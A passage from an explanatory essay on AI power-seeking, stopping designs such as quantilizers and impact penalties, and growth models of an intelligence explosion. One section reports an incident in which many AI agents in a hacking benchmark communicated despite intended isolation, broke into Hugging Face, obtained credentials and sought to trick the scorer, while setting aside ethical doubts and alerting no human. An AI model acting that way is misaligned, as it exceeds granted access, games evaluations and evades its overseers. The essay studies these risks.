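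His earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), adds that keeping options open is not the same as seeking power. It also argues that the theorems include little about designers, who will use some judgment, and that some of the threats in the models have simple technical fixes. He also objects to what he calls the "wise fool problem", in which an agent is clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to respond to moral reasons. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons.

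Thorstad acknowledges that an agent can know something is wrong and still do it, so the model's answer is limited evidence of what an agent would do during a long task. His standard is also higher than the question of oversight requires. An agent that gathers just enough access to get around its makers' checks has escaped their control in one respect, even if it would never try to disempower humanity.

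### Designs meant to stop

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for settling on an option that is good enough. A satisficing agent accepts any plan whose chance of success passes a threshold. With a threshold of 99 per cent, the paperclip agent could stop after its first count. But the rule doesn't determine which acceptable plan the agent chooses. Filling a city with counting machines would also pass the threshold, as would building a maximising agent and giving it the job. The safety of satisficing therefore depends on the order in which the agent considers its plans, and a very high threshold brings back much of the original escalation.

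Quantilizing, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, keeps the agent close to ordinary behaviour. The designers start with a distribution of actions, such as those a person might take in the same job. The agent ranks the actions by how well they serve the goal and picks at random from the best fraction *q*, giving common actions more weight than rare ones. If *q* is 0.1, no action becomes more than ten times (1/*q*) as likely as in the original distribution. If people would cause a disaster once in a million attempts, the agent would cause one at most once in 100,000.

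That guarantee is useless if the ordinary behaviour is dangerous. It also weakens when the agent quantilizes each step separately, since the factor of ten can become 100 after two steps and ten billion after ten. Choosing among whole plans keeps the factor at ten, but designers then need a good model of the plans people would make, and such a model is hard to build for work nobody has done. The agent also gives up any brilliant plan that people would almost never think of.

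A side-effect penalty subtracts a measure of the agent's impact from its reward. Turner and colleagues proposed a version in 2019 that measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. Buying a factory to make 100 paperclips would make the agent better at achieving many other goals, so the penalty would be large. This addresses gains in power directly, but designers have to set the penalty high enough that the agent doesn't ignore it and low enough that the agent still does something useful.

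The comparison with doing nothing can also go wrong. Suppose an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If the penalty compares the result with a world in which the agent never acted and the vase broke, the agent may rescue the vase, collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive, but may miss effects that appear later. Omohundro's warning about barriers also applies, since a capable agent may find ways of gaining power that the penalty doesn't measure.

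### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, intending them to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents gained access to private records and code.

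An internal OpenAI research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening. The company later paused some of its training.

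METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Early coverage, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, had said they broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 cited access to the scorer or information about it as a reason, 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 wanted shared infrastructure or login credentials. Agents could have several reasons. METR used AI to classify them and did not have time to check the results in detail.

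The agents' situation was surprisingly close to the paperclip case. Many had exercises that couldn't be solved in the intended way, but within hours they found a general method for producing the required answers. They inferred from a paper about the test that the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer. OpenAI hadn't included that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Instead they spent days trying to make sure their success would count.

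Their conduct was power-seeking in the sense of Thorstad's Goal Pursuit. The agents sought access well beyond their assignment because it might help them pass, and some reasoned that general capabilities would be useful to the whole group. By 13 July they had also obtained administrator credentials for an internal OpenAI system, though METR doesn't know whether or how they used them.

There is much less evidence that they wanted power for its own sake. When Hugging Face cut off access, some of the remaining agents noted the failure and waited. Others had volunteered to gain information for the group through experiments likely to end their own runs. Omohundro's argument about self-preservation can account for this, because it holds that an agent protects itself only as long as that serves its goal, and many volunteers believed that their own exercise was already lost. It is harder to explain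 with his theory why agents helped others when they had nothing to gain.

The incident also makes Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o less reassuring. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. But these concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that tried to alert a human.

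How far this generalises is uncertain. The exercises told agents to hack, and commenters on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that the large number of impossible exercises made cheating more likely. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although that model had taken part.

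### Rivalry between makers

Capability can keep rising even if every agent stops when its task is done, because companies may go on building stronger agents to keep up with their rivals. Suppose two companies each decide whether to hold capability steady or scale it up. The invented figures below show how much each outcome is worth to each company.

| | Company B holds | Company B scales |
|---|---|---|
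| **Company A holds** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Company A scales** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Company A does better by scaling whether B scales or holds, and the same is true of B. So both scale and get 2, though both would rather hold and get 3. This can happen even if neither company wants runaway growth and each sincerely says it would stop if the other did.

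The outcome depends on the payoffs. If penalties cut the value of scaling while the other company holds from 4 to 2.5, neither company would gain by breaking an agreement to hold. But each would still scale if it expected the other to, so each would need some way to check that the other was holding. A company may also misjudge the payoffs, for instance by counting the profits from a stronger system and underestimating the chance of losing control of it.

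*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models competing AI teams and finds that the risk of an AI disaster can increase when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind may cut back on safety to catch up, and the leader may do the same to stay in front.

Competition also makes it harder to use agents designed to stop. A quantilizer gives up some of the best plans, and an agent with a heavy impact penalty may turn down profitable work. If customers prefer the agent that gets more done, a company that limits its own agents can lose business to one that doesn't. Staying ahead of a rival also requires more capability each time the rival improves.

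## When does self-improvement accelerate instead of fading?

Ambitious agents and competing companies could keep AI capability rising, but neither guarantees that the rise will speed up. Whether it does depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. If one AI system makes its successor 10 per cent better, and that successor makes the next system only 5 per cent better, progress is fading even though each system is better than the last.

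### Shrinking doubling times

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published an early mathematical model of an explosion in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985). In the simplest version, engineers double the speed of computers every two years. AI programs then take over the engineers' work and run on the computers they design. After the first doubling, they can do two years of work in one, so the second doubling takes a year. The third takes six months, and so on. These are the doubling times in the earlier example of singular growth, so computer speed in the model becomes infinite after four years.

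This works only if every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each took twice as much work as the last, the programs' added speed would only offset the added work, and speed would keep doubling every two years. If each took three times as much as the last, the doublings would take 2, 3 and then 4.5 years, and progress would fade.

The roboticist Hans Moravec refined the model in 1999 by separating computing power from the knowledge needed to build computers. He assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power by a fixed factor. When people do the research at a steady pace, knowledge grows linearly and computing power grows exponentially. That is roughly Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. When computers do the research, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, and both become infinite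 in a finite time.

Moravec also showed that growth is still singular with a weaker link, in which computing power rises with the square of knowledge. Computing power could rise this way if knowledge improved each computer and increased the number of computers in the same proportion. But if computing power rises only in direct proportion to knowledge, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil assumed in the simplest version of a 2001 model, the result is ordinary exponential growth.

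Human history offers a loose precedent. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer found that for most of the past million years, the world population's percentage growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. Each doubling therefore took about half as long as the last, which is Solomonoff's pattern. Kremer explained this with a feedback loop: more people have more ideas, everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, and better technology lets the same land feed more people.

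Estimates of prehistoric populations are rough, so Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. If his explanation was right, larger regions, which could hold more people, should have developed technology faster. By about 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by size.

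The pattern broke down in the twentieth century. World population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half, because people had fewer children as they became richer. Better technology no longer led to more people. Automated research could restore the feedback loop in another form, since a company can use better software to create more AI researchers without waiting for a new generation to grow up.

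In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the rate at which a system's intelligence rises as the optimization power applied to it (the amount of skilled effort) divided by its recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve). Suppose the system does all the work, so that optimization power is proportional to its intelligence. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance is constant, and only linear if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. If recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, growth is singular, meaning that intelligence would become infinite in a finite time. The ratio is useful for sorting the possibilities, but we can't use it to predict growth without knowing how recalcitrance changes.

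### The growth exponent

Most recent models make that choice with a single number. Let A be capability. If A grows at a rate proportional to its own size, the equation is dA/dt = kA, where dA/dt is the rate of change and k is a constant. To allow for rising or falling returns, economists raise A to a power:

dA/dt = kA^r

The power r is the growth exponent. If A doubles, absolute progress becomes 1.74 times as fast when r is 0.8, twice as fast when r is 1, and 2.30 times as fast when r is 1.2. The percentage growth rate is k times A^(r − 1), so as A grows, this rate falls if r is below 1 and rises if r is above 1.

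To solve the equation, divide both sides by A^r and add up the changes over time. Starting from A = 1, this gives:

- if r is 1, A = e^(kt)
- if r is anything else, A = [1 + (1 − r)kt]^(1/(1 − r))

When r is below 1, the expression in square brackets keeps growing, and A rises but stays finite. When r is above 1, the expression shrinks and reaches zero after 1/[(r − 1)k] years, when A becomes infinite.

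The figures below use k = 0.7 a year.

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 8.2 | 15 |
| 5 | 14 | 33 | 410 |
| 7 | 30 | 134 | 310 million |
| 7.14 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After one year the three cases differ by about a tenth, which is much less than the usual uncertainty in METR's time horizons, but after seven years they are very far apart. A small error in estimating r therefore matters far more than a small error in estimating k, which only changes how quickly the same growth happens.

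Each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. At r = 1.2 this factor is 0.87, so the doublings speed up gently at first. At r = 0.8 it is 1.15, so they slow down. Solomonoff's scenario, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, corresponds to r = 2, which is very high compared with the values researchers now consider plausible.

Fading growth can still be large. With r at 0.8, capability passes 30 times its starting level in seven years and reaches nearly 800 times that level in twenty.

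The clean division between growth that fades and growth that reaches infinity is also partly a result of the formula. Ord points out that economists chose a power of A because it is convenient, and that other rules give results in between. If dA/dt = A × log(A), for example, capability starting at 2 reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 170 after two and 1.1 million after three. This growth is super-exponential but not singular. In general, growth is singular only if the times needed for all the small steps on the way to infinity add up to a finite total.

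### Jones's research equation

A single exponent doesn't show where the acceleration comes from. For that, most economists start with a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Jones wanted to explain why rich countries had employed more and more researchers without their economies growing any faster. His equation, in the notation of recent work on AI, is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

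A is now the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, because some get in each other's way or try the same thing. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the level of technology halves the percentage growth a given team can achieve.

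With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, the percentage growth rate must fall. Keeping it steady requires ever more researchers, which is what Jones saw in the data. In Bostrom's terms, L^λ is the optimization power and A^(β − 1) is the recalcitrance.

AI differs from other technologies because it can be a researcher as well as a product. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds still better AI systems. Engineers also use fast chips to design faster ones, but better chips didn't multiply the number of engineers.

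To put this into the equation, let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, C. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the standard growth equation again, with an exponent of 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates when λ is greater than β, meaning that adding researchers speeds progress more than the increasing difficulty of new ideas slows it. If λ is 0.6, a β of 0.5 gives an exponent of 1.1 and growth accelerates, while a β of 0.7 gives an exponent of 0.9 and growth fades. Solomonoff and Moravec had used the same step years earlier, as Ord notes, but their AI researchers were improving hardware.

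Ord uses r for the growth exponent, but many papers on AI research use it for the ratio λ/β, which economists call the returns to research. Both are above 1 when growth accelerates, but they aren't equal. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the returns are 1.2 and the growth exponent is 1.1. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, the returns are still 1.2 but the exponent is only 1.05, so the acceleration is weaker. From here on, "returns" means the ratio. Returns of 1.2 mean that every doubling of the total research effort so far brings 1.2 doublings of efficiency.

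### Estimating the returns to software research

If research effort and technology both grow steadily, the returns to research equal the growth rate of technology divided by that of research effort. American productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) use these figures to calculate returns of about 0.27. Their more elaborate statistical model gives about 0.25. If returns to AI research were that low, automating it would give only a temporary boost.

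Even this familiar example is uncertain, because productivity and the number of researchers rose almost in step, which makes it hard to tell how much each exponent contributed. Erdil and colleagues had 66 yearly observations, but for estimating λ and β separately these were equivalent to only about three. They couldn't statistically rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers made no difference. The estimate of 0.25 depends on assuming that it did make a difference, which few people doubt.

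They estimate that returns for software are about 0.83, which is still below 1 but much closer to it than the figure for the whole economy. They based this on Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose long record of tested updates let them work out how much less computing power it needed over time to play equally well. Research progress can also be uneven. Part of Stockfish's improvement came in a single jump in 2020, when its developers added a neural network.

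Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied the same idea to AI in a 2025 report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They assumed AI had taken over all the research and asked whether the returns would exceed 1. The best data came from image recognition, where researchers at Epoch AI had found returns of around 1.4. However, image recognition isn't the same as building a general AI system, and the figures come from years when both the number of researchers and their computing power were growing.

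Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to correct for such differences in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, also from 2025. They adjusted the returns upwards because more efficient training also makes AI systems more capable and improvements after training add to those gains, then downwards because automated researchers would have to share a fixed stock of computers for their experiments. Their central estimate of the returns was 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

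Davidson and Houlden then ran simulations that varied the returns, the initial boost from automating research, and how far software could improve before it reached its limits. The returns fell as the software approached those limits. The researchers put the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of fitting more than ten years into one at about 20 per cent. The explosions lasted longest and went furthest when returns were high and the limits were distant.

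These percentages are less solid than they may look. A reader of the LessWrong version complained that half the inputs to the estimate of how much automation would speed up research were guesses by five employees of AI laboratories, and saw no justification for the figure for duplicated effort. This is a fair criticism of the precision, because simulating a range of guesses shows what follows from them but doesn't make them more accurate. The wide range for the returns is probably more informative than the 60 per cent.

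### Why more AI researchers may not be enough

Treating AI labour as a single quantity also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that by this logic some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

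The alternative is to divide AI research into many tasks that all contribute to the result. Efficiency is how much work AI can do on the tasks it has mastered with a given amount of computing power. Capability here means only the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Tadepalli shows that growth accelerates only if both improve fast enough, and that rapid improvement in one can't make up for slow improvement in the other.

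If AI can do half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, but total research capacity can't rise above about six times what the company's human staff could achieve alone, however many AI researchers it runs. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the ceiling is about 370 times. Both figures follow from the paper's formula and its estimate of how easily one task can substitute for another. Greater efficiency therefore increases research capacity only up to the ceiling set by AI's capability. Greater capability raises that ceiling, but without greater efficiency the company gains no extra AI workers and has to spread the same computing power over more tasks.

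The model replaces the single ratio λ/β with two:

- efficiency returns = λη/β
- capability returns = λμ/[(1 − σ)β]

When the level of AI technology rises by 1 per cent, efficiency rises by η (eta) per cent and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ (mu) per cent. σ (sigma) measures how easily tasks can replace one another. Growth accelerates if both returns are above 1. When η is 1, the efficiency returns equal λ/β, as in Jones's equation.

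Tadepalli estimated how quickly the share of tasks AI cannot do is shrinking by combining METR's time horizons with data on how long research and software tasks take people. The resulting estimate of capability returns is 3.45, with a 95 per cent range from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate of efficiency returns, based on earlier studies of algorithms, is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Growth accelerated in 49 per cent of simulations that varied all the uncertain inputs.

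The even odds mostly reflect uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerated, but 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues range from efficiency gains of 1.5 times a year, for the basic training of small models, to tenfold a year, for the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples every year, the first figure implies returns of about 0.4 and the second about 2.1. These studies measure different things, so part of the gap may disappear once researchers agree on what counts as efficiency.

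Tadepalli's result also covers only one obstacle. The model includes the computing power that runs automated researchers, but not what is needed to train new models and run experiments, so the chance of acceleration could be lower than in the simulations. It could also be higher if better AI finds ways to improve efficiency faster than in the past, since the estimate assumes that historical relationships will continue.

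### Adding up the loops

All these conditions are versions of a more general one. Cunningham and colleagues draw AI development as a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means the first helps produce the second. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in the second quantity when the first rises by 1 per cent. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1, growth accelerates. If the sum is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls.

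The basic model has two loops. In the first, current algorithmic efficiency affects how easily researchers find further improvements. In the second, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and the more capable systems find more improvements. The elasticities below are invented.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of efficiency on new improvements | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Effect of efficiency on capability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
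| Effect of capability on new improvements | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Strength of the loop through capability | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 |
| Sum of both loops | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Result | fades | accelerates |

Jones's equation with AI labour fits the same pattern. The direct loop has strength 1 − β and the loop through AI labour has strength λ, so the sum is 1 + λ − β. One advantage of the more general version is that researchers only need to measure how much research speeds up when AI systems improve, without knowing exactly how AI contributes.

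Good's "unquestionably" also fails here, because his argument only shows that the loop exists, and an explosion depends on how strong the loop is. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, which designs one that is 5 per cent better, with the gain halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, as Good says, yet the machines never become much more than 1.21 times as capable as the first.

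Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which ties design ability to intelligence, would rule out this particular series. But a designer who is 10 per cent better may still make smaller improvements if the remaining ones are more than 10 per cent harder to find. The argument therefore also needs a claim about how hard the next improvement is to find, and that difficulty has to be measured in each field.

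Full automation of AI research is neither sufficient nor necessary for acceleration. In Tadepalli's model, some tasks always remain for people to do, but growth can still accelerate if that remainder shrinks fast enough. If the elasticities later fall, the acceleration is temporary, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. On their rough calibration, the loops in AI research are still too weak to produce even a temporary acceleration.

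### Loops through other companies and the wider economy

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of recursive feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, much as a nuclear engineer uses a reactor's multiplication factor. When several organisations share improvements, the field can become self-amplifying even if no single organisation is, so the threshold for acceleration may be better assessed across the field than within one company.

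Suppose two equally advanced companies learn from each other's published work. A 1 per cent improvement in a company's own technology speeds up its research by 0.6 per cent, and a 1 per cent improvement in the other company's technology speeds it up by 0.5 per cent. Neither company would accelerate alone, because 0.6 is below 1. But when both improve together, the effects add up to 1.1 and both accelerate. This fits Hanson's picture of progress shared among many firms. A company could therefore be part of a runaway loop even if it found none in its own laboratory.

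Other loops depend on money. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, and AI can also help design them. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues on their 2026 working paper, describes loops that run through the whole economy, including the production of goods, software research and hardware research. In their account, explosive growth begins once each dollar the economy spends on running AI leads to more than a dollar of extra output.

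Using past estimates of the returns to research, Davidson and colleagues find that AI would need to automate only 13 per cent of tasks in every sector to reach that point. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because the returns to chip research have historically diminished much more slowly than the returns to other research.

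In their model, automating 8 per cent of tasks is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate, and automating 13 per cent makes growth explosive. Growth rises this steeply because gains lead to further gains, as neutrons released more neutrons in the Chicago pile. If every gain leads to a further gain *s* times as large, the total is 1/(1 − *s*) times the original gain, which is 2 times when *s* is 0.5 and 10 times when *s* is 0.9.

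The figure of 13 per cent is probably too low for the real economy, because Davidson and colleagues assume that the tasks people still do never limit total output, however much AI produces. They acknowledge that such bottlenecks are important. They also find that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach infinity in the model. In another illustrative calculation, which also ignores bottlenecks, the economy reaches infinity within six years with full automation of software research and a little automation everywhere else.

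## What would slow the growth or bring it to a halt?

Mathematical models in which capability becomes infinite in finite time treat improvement as continuous, so that every small gain immediately speeds up the next. In practice, AI development goes in rounds. A company trains a model, the model helps with research, and the results go into another model months later. Ord finds that this delay makes singular growth much harder to achieve, though it does less to rule out growth that is very fast but finite.

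### Growth in rounds

Suppose capability, A, starts at 1 and grows continuously at the rate dA/dt = A², with time in years. It becomes infinite after exactly one year. If the system instead improves in year-long rounds, adding A² to its capability at the end of each, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This growth is super-exponential but finite at every date. That would still be true if each round added more, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

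Singular growth therefore requires shorter and shorter rounds. The length of a round is the generation time, which also made the difference between an explosion and a gentle rise in a nuclear reactor. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, growth can't be singular, however large the gains are. Even a generation time that shrinks towards zero may not be enough. If the rounds take a year, then a half, a third and a quarter of a year, and so on, the first thousand take about 7.5 years and the first million about 14.4, and the total grows without limit. But if the first round takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds fit into one year.

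Ord turns this into a theorem. When growth comes in rounds, it is singular if both of these conditions hold, and only then:

- The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps.
- The gains from all the rounds add up without limit.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. In one of his examples, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years and multiplies capability, A, by 2 to the power A. Capability goes from 1 to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after just over two years it is a number with 620 digits. But the growth isn't singular, because the rounds don't shorten quickly enough. In his other example, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is barely shorter, and adds only 1/*n* to capability. This growth is singular, but after the same two years capability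 has only tripled. It reaches about 70 after fifty years and becomes infinite after about a hundred. Whether growth is singular is therefore a poor guide to whether people could cope with it.

The theorem also makes growth that is super-exponential but not singular the normal case. When improvement comes in rounds, growth is super-exponential whenever gains grow faster than capability itself, and it stays finite unless the rounds also shrink towards zero length. In continuous models such growth looks like an exception. The rule dA/dt = A × log(A) produces it, but squaring the logarithm is enough to make the growth singular. Ord suggests that the A × log(A) rule could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another. Kurzweil had favoured the same rule in 2003, since he found it hard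 to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

Generation time, which is how long one round of improvement takes, is easy to confuse with doubling time, which is how long capability takes to double. A loop that takes one second and doubles capability has the same doubling time as one that takes two seconds and quadruples it. If every round takes a year but multiplies capability by more than the last one did, the doubling time shrinks towards zero, but capability still doesn't become infinite in a finite time.

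### A floor of three months

In Solomonoff's model of ever faster computers, the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The twelfth doubling would take less than nine hours, and the thirtieth about a tenth of a second. Nobody could design and manufacture a computer that quickly. The table shows what happens if every doubling must take at least three months.

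| Round | Capability at the end | Year, without a floor | Year, with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.88 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 256 | 3.98 | 4.75 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 3.999 | 5.75 |
| All | infinite | 4.00 | never |

With the floor, growth stops accelerating after 3.75 years and settles at four doublings a year, a 16-fold increase each year. Capability never becomes infinite, but it passes a million times its starting level within eight years.

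Ord thinks a floor of some kind is very likely. AI research has many feedback loops, which take very different amounts of time. An agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Improving the main training process takes months. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the most advanced chips, could take decades. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system, so they soon run out of improvements if the rest stays the same. For example, an agent that keeps rewriting the scaffold around an unchanged model will probably make only limited progress.

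He describes a plausible course for an explosion with such a floor. At first, human researchers set the pace and growth is exponential. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs, so this phase is super-exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally capability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

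Once rounds of improvement can't get any shorter, growth is exponential only if each round multiplies capability by about the same factor. If each round adds a fixed amount instead, growth is linear. If ideas get harder to find, the gains may shrink while the rounds are still getting shorter, and the fast exponential phase might never arrive.

### Why measurements can't settle it

For the first 3.75 years, the dates in the table are the same with and without the floor. Someone who recorded capability perfectly during that time still couldn't tell whether it was heading for infinity in three months or for steady growth. Ord makes the general point that whether growth is singular depends on the whole curve, including the part that hasn't happened yet. Growth can still speed up or slow down later.

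This limits what researchers can learn from the elasticities that Cunningham and colleagues want to measure. A value above 1 is evidence that growth will keep accelerating, and a value below 1 is evidence against it, but neither is proof. The problem is worst near 1, where current measurements are much too rough to tell the two cases apart. It would help to know how the elasticity has been changing and how much further companies can cut the generation time.

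A separate problem is that some measures of capability can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. One example is the average number of tasks per failure, which is 10 at 90 per cent reliability, 100 at 99 per cent and 1,000 at 99.9 per cent. At 100 per cent the system never fails, so the average is infinite, though it has only gone from very reliable to perfectly reliable.

An infinity can come from the way a quantity is measured. The first mathematical description of a black hole, from 1916, contained an infinity at the hole's outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates. Ord worries that an infinite METR time horizon could be a similar artefact, since the horizon is somewhat like the time between failures, which is infinite for a system that never fails. He is also cautious about "effective compute", which combines computing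 power with software efficiency. Even an unlimited amount might not make current systems good at work that can't be marked automatically.

### Experiments and the people who plan them

A shortage of some input could slow growth well before the rounds reach their minimum length. Much of the debate is about the computing power that laboratories use to test ideas. Automated researchers could multiply quickly, but if every idea needs a large experiment and the number of chips is fixed, most of the researchers would be waiting for chips.

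Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. Inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity for AI research.

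The figures below show why it matters. They use a standard formula, also used in the paper, with equal weight on labour and experimental computing power. Total research effort starts at 1, and research labour rises while computing power stays fixed.

| Research labour | Substitutes (2.58) | Borderline (1) | Complements (0.5) | Perfect complements (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
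| 100 | 35 | 10 | 1.98 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 330 | 32 | 1.998 | 1 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a thousand times as much labour would less than double the research effort. Growth could then accelerate only if new ideas became easier to find as technology advanced. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because if it were true, a fixed team of human researchers could have set off explosive growth without AI.

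One study used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024, a period when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. When the input is measured as raw computing power, the laboratories shifted from labour to computing by proportionally more than the relative price changed. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so the two inputs look like strong substitutes.

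The second estimate counts experiments close to the size of the best current models. These models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive even as computing power became cheaper. The laboratories kept paying for the experiments instead of replacing them with more staff, which suggests that experiments and staff are complements. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

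So the same data give the first column of the table or the last, depending on whether research needs larger experiments as models grow. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which is right. Raw computing power is easier to measure, but adding the size of the training runs to the calculation changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if raw computing power were the correct input.

The data also lacked crucial figures for research computing power, so the researchers assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. But Epoch AI, in an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, put the share of OpenAI's research and development computing that went to experiments that year at about 90 per cent, with only 10 per cent going to final training runs. A wrong ratio wouldn't matter much if the true one had stayed constant.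 If it changed a lot, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong, because assuming a constant ratio implies that every laboratory could run the same number of large experiments every year.

Laboratories may find ways around a shortage of computing power. If a laboratory can predict how a large model will behave from one a thousandth of its size, it can run a thousand small experiments with the computing power needed for one large one. A fixed advantage like this raises the limit on growth only once, but the limit would keep rising if AI systems kept getting better at learning from small experiments.

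An experiment could settle more than further analysis of the same records. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress, though they concede that this would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

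### Training runs and data

Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be useful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic efficiency has improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for large models, compared with 1.5 for small ones. Researchers usually assume instead that algorithmic efficiency and the computing power used for training multiply each other, so a tenfold improvement in either has the same effect.

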